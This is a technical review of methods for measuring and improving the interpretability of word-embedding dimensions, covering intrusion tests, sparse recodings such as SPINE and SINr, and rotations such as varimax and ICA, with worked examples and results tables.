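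Suppose the top ten words on a dimension, in order, are *king*, *queen*, *piano*, *oxygen*, *throne*, *violin*, *duke*, *tablespoon*, *crown* and *insulin*. The list has two categories, and the bottom end of the dimension contains no words from either:

| Category | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty: king, queen, throne, crown | 2 of 4 in the top 4: 50 | 3 of 4 in the top 8: 75 |
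| Music: piano, violin, flute, drum, opera | 1 of 5 in the top 5: 20 | 2 of 5 in the top 10: 40 |
| Dimension (highest) | 50 | 75 |

If the embedding had one other dimension, with a score of 20 at λ = 1, the embedding would score 35.

Şenel and colleagues applied this to 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for the 50,000 most common words in Wikipedia. With λ = 5, GloVe scored 12.0 out of 100 and random vectors scored 5.1. For a typical GloVe dimension, only about an eighth of the words in the best-matching category were near the top or bottom of the dimension's ranking. Random vectors score above zero because each dimension's score is the best of 220 comparisons, some of which match by chance. GloVe's score is more than twice as high, but Şenel and colleagues reasonably describe it as close to the random baseline on this scale.

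The researchers also built a set of vectors from GloVe with one dimension for each SEMCAT category, and it scored 71.3. The score was high partly because they used the same categories to build and test the dimensions. When they tested with only 30 of the categories, the score fell to 38.9, while GloVe's fell from 12.0 to 8.4. The dimensions were just as readable as before, but the test no longer included most of their categories.

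A dimension gets no credit for a meaning that SEMCAT leaves out. In the small example, *duke* adds nothing to the score because the royalty list doesn't include it. The axis of people called David would also score badly, however obvious its theme. Şenel and colleagues removed lists based on parts of speech, so a dimension for past-tense verbs would have no matching category either. They acknowledge that people can group words in almost unlimited ways, such as *sun*, *lemon* and *honey* by colour, or *snail*, *tractor* and *tortoise* by speed. They argue that extra categories make less and less difference, since going from 90 to 110 raised GloVe's score only from 11.4 to 12.0. But the extra categories were all of the same kind, so this result is weak evidence of what would happen if the list included grammar or colour.

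Ficsor and Berend, in *Analysing the semantic content of static Hungarian embedding spaces*, argue that averaging the highest scores can make an embedding look more interpretable than it is. For each category, their version takes the score on the one dimension that best separates it from other words, then averages over categories instead of dimensions. An embedding with a clear dimension for every category and 200 meaningless ones could score very well on this version, but the meaningless dimensions would lower its average under the original method.

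SEMCAT is also only in English, so Ficsor and Berend made a Hungarian list, which has 91 categories and 2,760 words. An intrusion test doesn't need a category list, only judges who speak the language. In *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022) ran one on vectors from a large French corpus.

### When two answers are right

Some items have more than one reasonable answer. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives the example *apple, orange, android*, where the intruder is *android* if the theme is fruit and *orange* if it is operating systems. Adding *pear* and *plum* would make *android* the intruder, and adding *windows* and *linux* would make it *orange*, so larger items are usually less ambiguous. Ambiguity may still lower scores a little. Chang and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.235) between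 a topic's precision and the number of dictionary senses its displayed words had.

Words with several senses are a more serious problem for the distance ratio, because people use the whole group to work out which sense of *apple* is relevant, while an embedding has only one distance between *apple* and *orange*, whatever the other words are. Klindt and colleagues conclude that scores based on comparing words two at a time are not enough, and call for similarity measures that take context into account.

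### Beyond the top words

An intrusion item shows four or five of a dimension's words, out of a vocabulary that may have hundreds of thousands. Sun and colleagues point out that even if one dimension of word2vec captured the difference between *man* and *woman*, it would also be active for *parametric* and *bayesian*, where gender is irrelevant. The intrusion test does not show how to interpret the dimension's values for such words.

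The word intrusion test also doesn't show whether a dimension covers all the words it should. A dimension whose top words are *king*, *queen*, *throne* and *crown* can pass even if *duke* and *prince* have low values on it. Klindt and colleagues suggest that topic intrusion, a second test devised by Chang and colleagues, may be better at detecting such gaps. Judges see a document's title and opening along with four topics, and have to find the intruder. Three of the topics are the document's most probable ones, and the intruder has a low probability. Judges did well with a Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but poorly with one on books, which touches on history, science and commerce.

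The same idea would work for word vectors: show a word with three of its strongest dimensions and one weak one, and ask which doesn't belong. This comes closer to testing vector-level interpretability, which coherent dimensions alone don't guarantee. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) lists the strongest ICA axes of GloVe's vector for *light*:

| Axis, strongest first | Top words include |
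|---|---|
| Spectrum | light, ultraviolet, infrared |
| Function words | but, though, although |
| Boxing | welterweight, heavyweight, middleweight |
| Chemistry | salts, solvents, chlorine |
| Ordinal numbers | 23rd, 35th, 27th |

Each axis has an obvious theme and would probably pass an intrusion test. Boxing also makes sense once a reader thinks of light heavyweights. But it isn't clear how *although* or *35th* relates to *light*, and these are only five of the word's 300 values.

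A dimension can also be interpretable without affecting a program's output, as when a linear classifier gives it a weight of zero. Measuring its effect requires a different experiment. Aida and Bollegala removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the rest became at detecting changes in word meaning. The drop in performance shows how much the task depends on that dimension, whether or not people can interpret it.

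### Why explicit vectors seldom take these tests

Researchers seldom measure the interpretability of explicit vectors. Sun and colleagues test the accuracy of PPMI vectors with 40,000 and 388,723 dimensions, but they don't report distance ratios for them. The most similar method for which they do report a ratio compresses the 40,000-dimensional PPMI table into 300 sparse dimensions. It had the highest ratio, 1.55, but its dimensions, unlike those of an explicit vector, have no labels.

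This is probably because the tests were developed for dimensions that nobody could identify. A PPMI column headed *crown* already has a label, so testing it seems unnecessary. But the top words in a labelled column may not share a meaning, as in the column headed *bank*.

Explicit vectors might even do badly on the test. PPMI favours rare words in columns as well as rows, so the top of the *majesty* column could be royal names that most judges wouldn't recognise. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from their topic models because early trials had required too much encyclopedic knowledge. A column of names could fail the test even though it has a clear label and a consistent theme.

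The procedure in *Word Equations* (2020) suggests a fairer way to test explicit vectors. The paper used sparse vectors with labelled dimensions and started from the 20,000 most frequent words, which would exclude most obscure names. It ran the intrusion test both with and without the dimension's label as a hint. In one item, the hint is *ant* and the words are *beetle*, *insect*, *devote*, *bee* and *ants*. With explicit vectors, the score without hints would measure how coherent the columns are, and the improvement with hints would measure how much the labels help. A random sample of a few hundred columns would be enough.

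## Do sparse and non-negative vectors have readable dimensions?

One way to recover readability is to change the form of the vectors. *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding* (Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot, 2024) finds that most methods of this kind use vectors with many dimensions, mostly zeros, and no negative values.

### Why a few positive features should help

People describe a thing by naming a few of the properties it has. *SPINE* gives the example of Pittsburgh, which someone might describe by its erratic weather and large bridges, but not by its lack of the Statue of Liberty.

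Sparsity also deals with the problem of free axes. SGNS and GloVe fit the corpus equally well after any rotation, but an ℓ1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, depends on the axes. In the small corpus, *king* was (1, 0) before the 45-degree rotation and (0.71, 0.71) after it. The sums are 1 and 1.41, so the penalty favours the unrotated version, whose dimensions stand for *crown* and *juice*.

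A ban on negative values would rule out the rotated version too, because *apple* becomes (−0.71, 0.71). It also stops a model from describing words by subtraction. If negative values are allowed, a model could represent *apple* as "fruit and vegetables" minus "vegetables", and a reader who looked only at the positive part would wrongly associate *apple* with vegetables. Under the ban, the model needs a feature for fruit.

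Neither sparsity nor non-negativity guarantees that a dimension means anything. A dimension can be zero for almost every word and nonzero for a few words that have nothing in common.

### Sparse features from counts

Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell introduced non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE) in 2012, a year before word2vec. It starts from PPMI data and looks for a new vector a for each word, along with a table D, the dictionary, that all words share. Each row of D is a feature, and a gives the amount of each feature in the word. With x as the word's original vector, NNSE minimises the sum over all words of:

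|x − aD|² + λ‖a‖₁, with no entry of a below zero

The first term measures how badly the features reproduce x. ‖a‖₁ is the ℓ1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. The rows of D can have length at most 1, because otherwise the program could halve every a and double D, which would reduce the penalty without making any entry of a zero.

SVD compresses the same kind of data without the sparsity penalty or the ban on negative values. Klindt and colleagues report that judges found 46% of the intruders in 300-dimensional SVD vectors and 92% in NNSE vectors. The two methods predicted people's behaviour in experiments and their brain activity about equally well. NNSE typically uses 1,000 dimensions, which may account for part of the gain. Still, both methods compress counts, which suggests that much of SVD's unreadability comes from how it compresses them rather than from compression itself.

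### Recoding a finished embedding

Faruqui and colleagues applied the same idea to embeddings that someone had already trained. Here x is a word's dense vector, and the dictionary has more features than x has dimensions, which makes the new vectors "overcomplete". For GloVe and skip-gram, 300 dimensions became 3,000. With a and x written as columns, the quantity to minimise for each word is:

|x − Da|² + λ‖a‖₁

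A further penalty keeps the entries of D small, for the same reason that NNSE limits the length of its features.

The extra features allow a direction between two axes to be a separate dimension. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and a word's dense vector is (0.71, 0.71). The first two features can reproduce it with a penalty of 0.71 + 0.71, or about 1.4, but the third can do so alone with a penalty of 1. The features still have no names, whereas each feature in *Word Equations* is an actual word.

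Judges found 71% of the intruders in the sparse vectors, compared with 57% in the dense ones. The researchers recoded four embeddings in all and compared performance before and after on seven tasks: SimLex-999, sentiment, question types, three pairs of newsgroup topics, and the grouping of three-word phrases such as *blood pressure medicine*. These are the averages, with correlations multiplied by 100:

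| Vectors | GloVe | Skip-gram | Average of all four embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 78.0 | 71.0 |
| Same length, each value replaced by 1, 0 or −1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 69.8 |
| Same length, each value replaced by 1 or 0 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 69.0 |
| Sparse, 10 or 20 times longer | 79.4 | 79.4 | 75.2 |

Readability and performance both went up, with no apparent trade-off, but the improvement seems to depend on the vectors' length. The two simplified versions that kept the original length did slightly worse than the dense vectors, and GloVe's average rose steadily as the sparse vectors grew from 300 to 3,000 dimensions.

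A little algebra suggests why. Six of the seven tasks train a classifier, which gives each dimension a weight. If θ contains the weights for the dense vectors, then:

θ · x ≈ θ · (Da) = (Dᵀθ) · a

A linear classifier that uses the sparse vectors can therefore at least approximate any linear classifier that uses the dense ones, and it has 3,000 weights to adjust instead of 300. It could do better for that reason alone, whether or not a person can read the features. On SimLex-999, which has no weights to train, the correlation rose from 36.9 to 38.9 for GloVe but fell from 43.6 to 41.7 for skip-gram.

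The new vectors also still have many non-zero values. GloVe's are 91% zeros, but they have 3,000 dimensions, which leaves a reader about 270 active values to interpret, nearly as many as in the original vectors.

### How SPINE's autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. SPINE's input x is a 300-dimensional GloVe or word2vec vector, and its hidden layer has 1,000 units. The network computes:

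z = f(xW₁ + b₁)

x̃ = zW₂ + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and x̃ is the reconstruction. After training, z is the word's new vector. Each hidden unit adds its own row of W₂ to the output, much as each feature in a dictionary does. The function f replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1, and leaves the rest alone. The loss has three terms, which SPINE weights equally:

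loss = reconstruction loss + average sparsity loss + partial sparsity loss

The reconstruction loss is the average of |x − x̃|² over all words. During training, the program adds random noise to the input, so the network has to learn features that are robust to small changes in the input.

The average sparsity loss penalizes units that are too active across the vocabulary. A unit whose average value over all words is ρ adds max(0, ρ − 0.15)² to the loss. For example, a unit that averages 0.25 adds 0.01, while units that average 0.15 or less add nothing.

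That term alone would allow a unit to have the value 0.15 for every word, which isn't sparse. The partial sparsity loss prevents this by summing z(1 − z) over the units and averaging the total over words. The expression is zero when z is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.25, when z is 0.5. A unit stuck at 0.15 adds 0.1275 per word to this loss, while a unit with the value 1 for 15% of the words and 0 for the rest adds nothing to either term. The values also need a cap, because if z could reach 3, z(1 − z) would be −6, and the network could lower its loss by making values larger.

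Subramanian and colleagues, who designed SPINE, also tried replacing its two sparsity terms with an ℓ1 penalty. The ℓ1 penalty is the same whether one dimension is zero for every word, which would make it useless, or two dimensions are each zero for half the words. At the same reconstruction quality, SPINE's original terms gave higher scores on an automatic measure of whether a dimension's top words belong together. Researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders to language models, as in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

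The difference is easy to see in the three strongest dimensions for *remote*:

| word2vec | SPINE, made from word2vec |
|---|---|
| basilica, sensory, ranger, chapel | villages, hamlet, villagers, village |
| microsoft, sr, malaysia, jan | mountainous, hilly, impoverished, poorest |
| capt, obey, tents, overdose | button, buttons, click, password |

SPINE has separated remote places from remote controls.

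### SPINE's results

Subramanian and colleagues ran the intrusion test on 300 dimensions from each set of vectors and counted the majority answer of three paid online workers. They also tested a non-negative, 1,000-dimensional version of the vectors that Faruqui and colleagues had proposed. The classification column below averages six tasks much like those in the earlier study, and all scores are out of 100:

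| Vectors | Intruders found | Classification | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0 | 79.0 | 66.8 |
| Sparse overcomplete, from GloVe | 28.2 | 81.1 | 66.8 |
| SPINE, from GloVe | 68.4 | 82.1 | 64.8 |
| word2vec | 26.1 | 81.4 | 68.4 |
| Sparse overcomplete, from word2vec | 41.8 | 83.3 | 63.7 |
| SPINE, from word2vec | 74.8 | 81.9 | 62.8 |

Random guessing would find 20% of the intruders, so workers did barely better than chance on the original dimensions and far better on SPINE's. All three workers chose the same word for nearly half of SPINE's questions, compared with about a fifth for the original embeddings.

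Subramanian and colleagues suggest that classifiers improved because sparse features capture the important characteristics of words, but the table offers little support for this. The sparse overcomplete vectors were much harder to read than SPINE's, yet they improved classification by about as much on average and had the best score when made from word2vec. They were as long as SPINE's, so the extra weights are again a simpler explanation.

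On WordSim-353, where extra weights can't help, SPINE's vectors scored 2.0 points lower than the original GloVe vectors and 5.6 points lower than the original word2vec vectors. The test also left out 59 of the 353 pairs because SPINE's vocabulary of about 17,000 common words didn't cover them.

The settings that gave SPINE the most coherent dimensions also gave poor reconstructions and poor results on downstream tasks. The researchers therefore set a limit on the reconstruction loss and chose the most coherent version within it.

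The number of hidden units involved a similar trade-off. Interpretability got worse with 500 units and improved with 2,000 or more, but the larger sizes came at what Subramanian and colleagues call a "severe cost" in downstream performance. Performance may have dropped because the sparsity terms add up over units, so doubling the units roughly doubles the influence of those terms while the reconstruction still covers the same 300 numbers.

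In the extreme case, each word would have its own dimension. Subramanian and colleagues describe such vectors as highly interpretable, and a reader would know what each dimension meant. But *king* and *queen* would have a cosine of 0, just like *king* and *apple*. An intrusion test wouldn't work properly either, since each dimension would have one top word and all the other words would be tied for second. A dimension such as *villages, hamlet, villagers, village* is already partway to this extreme. It is easy to name, but it gives a reader little more information than the word *village* would.

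### Groups of words as dimensions

SINr, which Thibault Prouteau and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids dense embeddings altogether. It treats the vocabulary as a network, with each word as a point. Two words have a link if they occur together at least as often as chance predicts, and the weight of the link is the number of times they do. A standard algorithm called Louvain then divides the network into communities, groups of words with many links among themselves. Each community becomes a dimension, and a word's value on it is:

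value(w, C) = (weight of links from w to words in C) / (weight of all links from w)

Suppose *mint* has links with a total weight of 10, of which 6 go to a cooking community, 3 to one about coins and 1 to one about guitars. Its vector has the values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for these communities and zero for every other, and no value can be negative.

SINr in effect merges the columns of an explicit table into groups. Each dimension then represents a group of contexts instead of a single one, but a reader can still look up which contexts are in the group. On the British National Corpus (BNC), SINr sorted 58,687 words into 8,454 communities, or about seven words each. Compression therefore doesn't have to destroy the link between a dimension and named contexts, though reducing to 8,454 dimensions is much milder compression than reducing to 300.

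The top words on SINr's three strongest dimensions for *mint* include *oregano* and *diced* for the first, *Gibson* and *charvel* for the second, and *minted* and *hoards* for the third. Prouteau and colleagues trace the second dimension to classified advertisements in the BNC for guitars in mint condition. SPINE's third dimension for the same word has *dial*, *screams* and *vibration*, which are harder to explain.

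Averaged over ten training runs on the BNC, the scores were:

| Test | word2vec, 300 dimensions | SPINE, 1,000 | SINr, 8,454 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| SCWS (rated pairs, including verbs and adjectives) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Sorting 200 nouns into 17 categories | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Both readable methods lose a few points on every test in the table. SINr has the advantage that a word's nearest neighbours change the least from run to run. Between two runs of word2vec, 38% to 50% of them changed, and for SPINE the figure was mostly above 80%. A conclusion drawn from one SPINE model may not hold for another trained on the same text.

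### A harder intrusion test

The judges in the SPINE study saw only common words. In the French intrusion test, Prouteau and colleagues kept a vocabulary of 323,000 words, which they consider more realistic. Nineteen master's students judged 200 dimensions from each of three sets of vectors, with three or four students per item. Each item had three top words and an intruder. The students didn't have to pick a single word, so there were six possible outcomes:

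| Percentage of answers | SPINE, 1,000 dimensions | SINr, 22,807 | SINr, 4,708 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the intruder | 36 | 31 | 35 |
| Hesitated between the intruder and another word | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| Chose a wrong word | 14 | 18 | 12 |
| Hesitated between two wrong words | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Thought all four words belonged together | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Saw no connection between the words | 19 | 14 | 15 |

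When students settled on one word from a SPINE item, they were right 72% of the time (36 out of 50), far above the 25% expected from guessing, but they settled on one word only half the time. SPINE's 75% in English is therefore probably too high an estimate for a full vocabulary, although the different answer format accounts for some of the drop.

The French test included no dense vectors, so it can't show how much SPINE or SINr improved on them. Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot compare SINr's 62%, the total of the first, second and fifth rows, with the 26% for word2vec in the SPINE study. This comparison unfairly favors SINr because the 62% includes hesitations and cases where students missed the intruder, while the workers who judged word2vec had to pick one word out of five.

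### Cutting each word to ten features

Sparse vectors usually have far more active dimensions per word than the ten or so that Guillot and colleagues, drawing on psychology, set as their target for readability. The SPINE vectors in their study were about 95% zeros, but they had 8,454 dimensions on the BNC, so each word still had about 420 active ones.

As a remedy, they kept the k highest values for each word and set the rest to zero, lowering k from 250 to 10. For word2vec, which has negative values, they kept the values farthest from zero. They then repeated the similarity tests.

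Scores stayed about the same down to 50 active dimensions, and SINr's improved, perhaps because its smallest values reflect chance co-occurrences. With ten, scores fell for all three methods, most sharply for word2vec, though the vectors still agreed somewhat with human ratings. Some loss is expected, because if *mint* keeps only ten dimensions out of thousands and *thyme* keeps ten others, their cosine is 0, however similar they were before.

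Word2vec's scores held up with as few as 50 active dimensions, but its dimensions were no easier to read, because setting small values to zero doesn't change the axes. With 100 active dimensions, one of the strongest for *insulin* was still the one with *scalar* and *tablespoon* among its top words.

Guillot and colleagues also replaced every non-zero value with 1, so that a vector only records which features a word has. SPINE and SINr lost some accuracy but stayed in the same range, while word2vec's scores collapsed. Binary values would make a ten-feature description simpler still, but nobody in the study tried to read one. The claim that people can make sense of these vectors therefore remains a hypothesis, and the researchers call for a way to measure vector-level interpretability.

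Vectors can also be too sparse. In *Interpretability of Hungarian embedding spaces using a knowledge base*, Balogh, Berend and colleagues recoded the vectors of 17,000 Hungarian words into 1,000 dimensions, with between 99.66% and 99.92% zeros. Words had an average of 3.4 active dimensions at the lowest sparsity and 0.8 at the highest. With an average of 0.8, at least about a fifth of the words must have no active dimensions.

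The researchers then automatically matched each dimension with an entry in ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. One dimension matched with *adult* had Hungarian words for "mature" and "adult" at the top, but another, matched with *hard disk*, had words for plant tissue. A third, matched with *accident*, had words for cars at the top and words for *ambulance*, *collision* and *speeding* further down, so the top words alone gave an incomplete picture of it.

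### Which ingredient matters?

Sparse vectors don't have to be non-negative to have readable dimensions. Judges found more intruders in Faruqui and colleagues' sparse vectors, which could have negative values, than in the dense originals.

Vectors can have all three properties and still have dimensions that are hard to read. Judges in the SPINE study found only 28% of the intruders in the sparse overcomplete vectors made from GloVe, although these were sparse, non-negative and 1,000 dimensions long. The 71% that Faruqui and colleagues reported came only from the dimensions that varied most, whereas the SPINE study sampled dimensions at random.

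Subramanian and colleagues attribute SPINE's results to the flexibility of a neural network, which they contrast with linear methods. *Interpretable Neural Embeddings with Sparse Self-Representation* (2023) gives a similar explanation for its own results, which it measured with distance ratios rather than judges. This explanation seems weak for SPINE, which reconstructs each vector as a weighted sum of features, just as a dictionary method does. A dictionary method also searches for the best code for each word separately, which is at least as flexible as passing every word through the same layer, as SPINE does.

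Two other differences look more important. SPINE limits the activity of each dimension separately, while an ℓ1 penalty limits only the total. Subramanian and colleagues also chose SPINE's settings to make its dimensions coherent, while Faruqui and colleagues chose theirs to do well on WordSim-353. Nobody has used human judges to separate these effects. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the partial sparsity loss, they measured how sparsity changed but not how many intruders people could find.

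The evidence on vector length is mixed. As dimensions were added, SPINE became more readable but less useful for downstream tasks. SINr showed the opposite pattern. Students did slightly better with 4,708 dimensions than with 22,807, while on the BNC a model with 67,260 communities scored 0.63 on MEN and one with 4,674 scored 0.51. Sun and colleagues got their best distance ratio from PPMI data with only 300 sparse dimensions. Readable dimensions therefore don't seem to require a long vector, though extra length may help when using a particular method.

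### Were the tasks hard enough?

The classification tasks were poorly suited to revealing a loss. In one, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey was already 95.5% accurate with GloVe vectors and reached 96.2% with SPINE, a difference of six posts out of 796. Most of the classifiers also used the average of a text's word vectors, so a few obvious words can determine the answer even if the vectors have lost finer distinctions.

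None of these studies tested analogies either, although explicit vectors fell furthest behind SGNS on grammatical analogies. An easily named dimension, such as one for villages or cooking, wouldn't help to tell *walk* from *walking*.

Similarity tests are stricter because they use the vectors directly, and on these tests accuracy does drop. On WordSim-353, SPINE lost between 2 and 12 points across the two studies. SINr lost 3 points on the BNC and 6 on a smaller American corpus, where SPINE lost 12. In Levy and colleagues' experiments, explicit PPMI vectors scored only about two points below SGNS on average over six similarity tests. The corpora and settings differ, but on similarity alone, SPINE and SINr may lose as much accuracy as explicit PPMI vectors, which keep a label on every dimension.

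## Can rotating a dense embedding make its axes readable?

Making vectors sparse tends to lower their scores on similarity tests by a few points. Rotating them can't change their scores on similarity or analogy tests, because those tests use only dot products and cosines, which rotation preserves. So if some rotation of a word2vec model has readable axes, the model didn't need unreadable axes to perform as well as it does. Finding that rotation is hard because every rotation does equally well on the training objective.

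### The varimax criterion

Psychologists faced this problem decades before word2vec. Factor analysis, which explains the answers to a questionnaire by a few underlying factors, also produces axes that can turn freely. The most popular remedy is varimax, which Kaiser introduced in 1958. As *An Overview of Statistical Data Analysis* (2019) explains, it looks for axes on which each factor has a few large values and many values near zero. For word vectors, varimax picks the rotation that maximises:

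V = Σⱼ [ (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢⱼ⁴ − ( (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢⱼ² )² ]

Here yᵢⱼ is the value of word i on dimension j, and n is the number of words. The part in square brackets is the variance of the squared values in one column. It is zero if all the squares are equal, and high if some are large and the rest are close to zero.

In the small corpus, *king* and *queen* were (1, 0) and *apple* was (0, 1). The squares in the first column are 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 2/3, so their variance is (1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9) / 3, or 2/9. Turning the axes gives:

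| Rotation | Squares in column 1 (king, queen, apple) | Squares in column 2 | Variance of each column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2/9 |
| 22.5° | 0.85, 0.85, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.85 | 1/9 |
| 45° | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

Varimax therefore recovers the axes for *crown* and *juice*. It can't recover their order or signs, because turning the axes 90 degrees gives the same score of 2/9 per column. A reader still has to name each axis from its top words.

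*Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) notes that in fields such as Earth science, experts recognise the dimensions varimax produces as important factors. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) explains that varimax can recover the underlying factors if they are independent and most of their values are near zero, with a few extreme ones. If words were spread evenly in every direction, no rotation would be better than any other.

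### Rotated word2vec and GloVe

Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, trained 300-dimensional skip-gram and GloVe vectors on 1.7 billion words of Wikipedia, then rotated them using varimax, quartimax, parsimax and factor parsimony. These methods are designed to limit how many dimensions each word uses, how many words use each dimension, or both. Quartimax targets only the first, factor parsimony only the second, and varimax and parsimax target both but give the second very little weight.

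They measured readability with distance ratios, which are higher when the intruder stands out more:

| Vectors | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| Quartimax | 1.479 | 1.248 |
| Varimax | 1.477 | 1.289 |
| Parsimax | 1.596 | 1.261 |
| Factor parsimony | 1.300 | 1.102 |
| Sparse overcomplete | 1.089 | 1.050 |

The measure is more reliable here than in comparisons between different embeddings. A rotation doesn't move words closer together, so the ratio can rise only if the top words on the new axes were already close. But the measure may not match human judgment. Sparse overcomplete vectors (last row) scored below the originals, although human judges in two other studies identified more intruders in such vectors than in dense ones. No people judged the rotated axes, so the claim that they are more readable than sparse vectors is weakly supported.

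The top words look much better after rotation. One randomly chosen skip-gram dimension started with *householder*, *asked*, *indicted*, *there* and *ethnic*. After parsimax, randomly chosen dimensions included one with *twitter*, *facebook*, *youtube*, *myspace* and *internet*, and another with *paintings*, *portraits*, *painting*, *drawings* and *painter*. Some axes had a clear theme at both ends, but usually one end was clearer than the other. One axis with two clear ends had *years*, *month* and *weeks* at one end and *many*, *several* and *ago*, which often occur next to such words, at the other.

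As expected, the skip-gram scores on SimLex-999 (0.374) and on both halves of the Google analogy test were identical before and after rotation. Accuracy on four classification tasks changed by at most one percentage point. Park and colleagues also tried "oblique" versions, which change dot products because the axes don't have to stay at right angles. With oblique varimax, the SimLex-999 score rose to 0.422, but accuracy on grammatical analogies fell from 65.2% to 62.4%, and the distance ratio was lower than with ordinary varimax.

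*Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) gives a reason to doubt that rotation can help, because no rotation changes the average score over all dimensions on its measure of interpretability. It scores a dimension by taking every pair of words, multiplying their two values on that dimension by their dot product, and adding up the results. In the small corpus, the *crown* and *juice* columns score 4 and 1, and the two columns after the 45-degree rotation score 2.5 each. But the measure counts every word in the vocabulary, while a reader looks only at the top few, and a rotation can make those few more coherent without changing the average.

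### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) separates mixed signals, such as several voices in one recording. A sum of many independent signals tends to follow a bell curve, so an axis whose values least resemble a bell curve is the most likely to carry a single signal. In word vectors, most words usually fall near zero on such an axis, and a few lie far out on one side.

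ICA first whitens the vectors, which means shifting them so that each dimension averages zero, removing the correlations between dimensions, and rescaling each dimension to a variance of 1. It then rotates the whitened vectors until the distributions of values along the dimensions are as far from bell curves as possible.

Whitening stretches weak directions and shrinks strong ones, so unlike a rotation, it changes cosines, just as doubling one dimension did for *king* and *pomegranate*. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, measured the effect on 300-dimensional SGNS vectors trained on 17 million words. Whitening lowered the average score from 0.62 to 0.54 on analogies and from 0.48 to 0.45 on similarity.

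A user can avoid this loss by finding the rotation on whitened vectors and applying it to the unwhitened ones. The scores then stay at 0.62 and 0.48, but the columns are correlated. Yamagiwa and colleagues report distance ratios only for whitened vectors. The ratios were 1.04 with no rotation, 1.13 for principal components, 1.26 for varimax and 1.57 for ICA.

The unwhitened vectors also gave encouraging results when the researchers kept only the ten largest values in each word's vector. The ICA axes scored 0.41 on analogies and 0.39 on similarity, compared with 0.13 and 0.20 for the original axes. Guillot and colleagues set a target of about ten active dimensions for a readable word. Some words also break down clearly into topics. *Ferrari* has high values on an axis about cars and another about Italy, and *kurosawa* on axes about film and Japan.

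### Do the same axes turn up elsewhere?

ICA removes most of the arbitrariness that random initialization gives word2vec's axes. It first whitens the vectors, which undoes any stretching or skewing, and then finds the rotation that makes the columns least Gaussian. This fixes the axes except for their order and signs.

Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA separately to fastText vectors in seven languages, including English, Arabic and Japanese. They matched axes across languages by checking whether words and their translations had similar values. Axes for first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals appeared in all seven. English axes also matched axes from BERT, a language model, and from several image models. Principal components matched much less well.

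The match between languages is far from complete. The researchers translated English words by taking each word's values on the matched axes and finding the nearest word in the other language. This was correct 19% of the time, averaged over five languages, compared with 85% for a method trained directly on translation pairs. Using principal components instead gave 1%. ICA's accuracy hardly changed when the researchers randomly distorted each language's vectors, which suggests that its axes reflect the data rather than the arbitrary form of the vectors.

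ICA starts from a random point, so two runs on the same embedding differ slightly. Musil and Mareček compared two such runs and found that a large proportion of the axes in one correlated strongly with exactly one axis in the other.

### How many axes can people read?

In Musil and Mareček's intrusion test, judges found 42% of the intruders on ICA axes, compared with 31% on the original word2vec dimensions. For ICA, all three judges chose the intruder in 190 items, about twice as many as for word2vec, and agreed on the same wrong word in only 82.

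Judges picked the intruder in 42% of the items, which after correcting for lucky guesses suggests they recognised it in about 27%, or roughly 276 items. The items covered both ends of all 512 axes, so if only one end of an axis can be readable, a little over half the axes are readable. The same calculation gives about a quarter for word2vec.

Musil and Mareček also assigned each word to the axis on which its value was farthest from zero, then checked whether the words assigned to each axis were mostly at one end. About 360 of the axes were one-sided. They suggest that these are the interpretable ones and that the rest mostly contain noise. ICA returns as many axes as the user requests, up to the number of dimensions, even if the data contain fewer themes.

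Readable axes can also be combined. In vectors trained on fiction, Musil and Mareček multiplied each word's values on two axes, one about sound and one about animals. The products were highest for *growl*, *barking* and *purr*. Combining the clothing and army axes gave *fatigues* and *uniforms*. They picked these examples by hand, so it isn't clear how often such combinations work.

### Rotating towards a chosen property

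Varimax and ICA leave the reader to discover what each axis means. A supervised rotation starts from a property the reader already cares about, such as sentiment, and gathers it into one or a few dimensions. Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, introduced a method of this kind called Densifier. It needs a list of words labelled, for example, positive or negative. For a single dimension, it looks for the direction q of length one that maximises:

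α Σ |q · (v − w)| over pairs with different labels − (1 − α) Σ |q · (v − w)| over pairs with the same label

The first sum pushes positive and negative words apart along q, and the second keeps words with the same label together. The setting α balances the two.

Suppose *king* and *queen* in the small corpus are labeled "royal" and *apple* isn't. The best direction is (0.71, −0.71), which gives *king* and *queen* 0.71 and *apple* −0.71. This is the first column of the 45-degree rotation, which has the lowest possible varimax score. The direction is readable as "royal or not" only because the words were already labeled that way.

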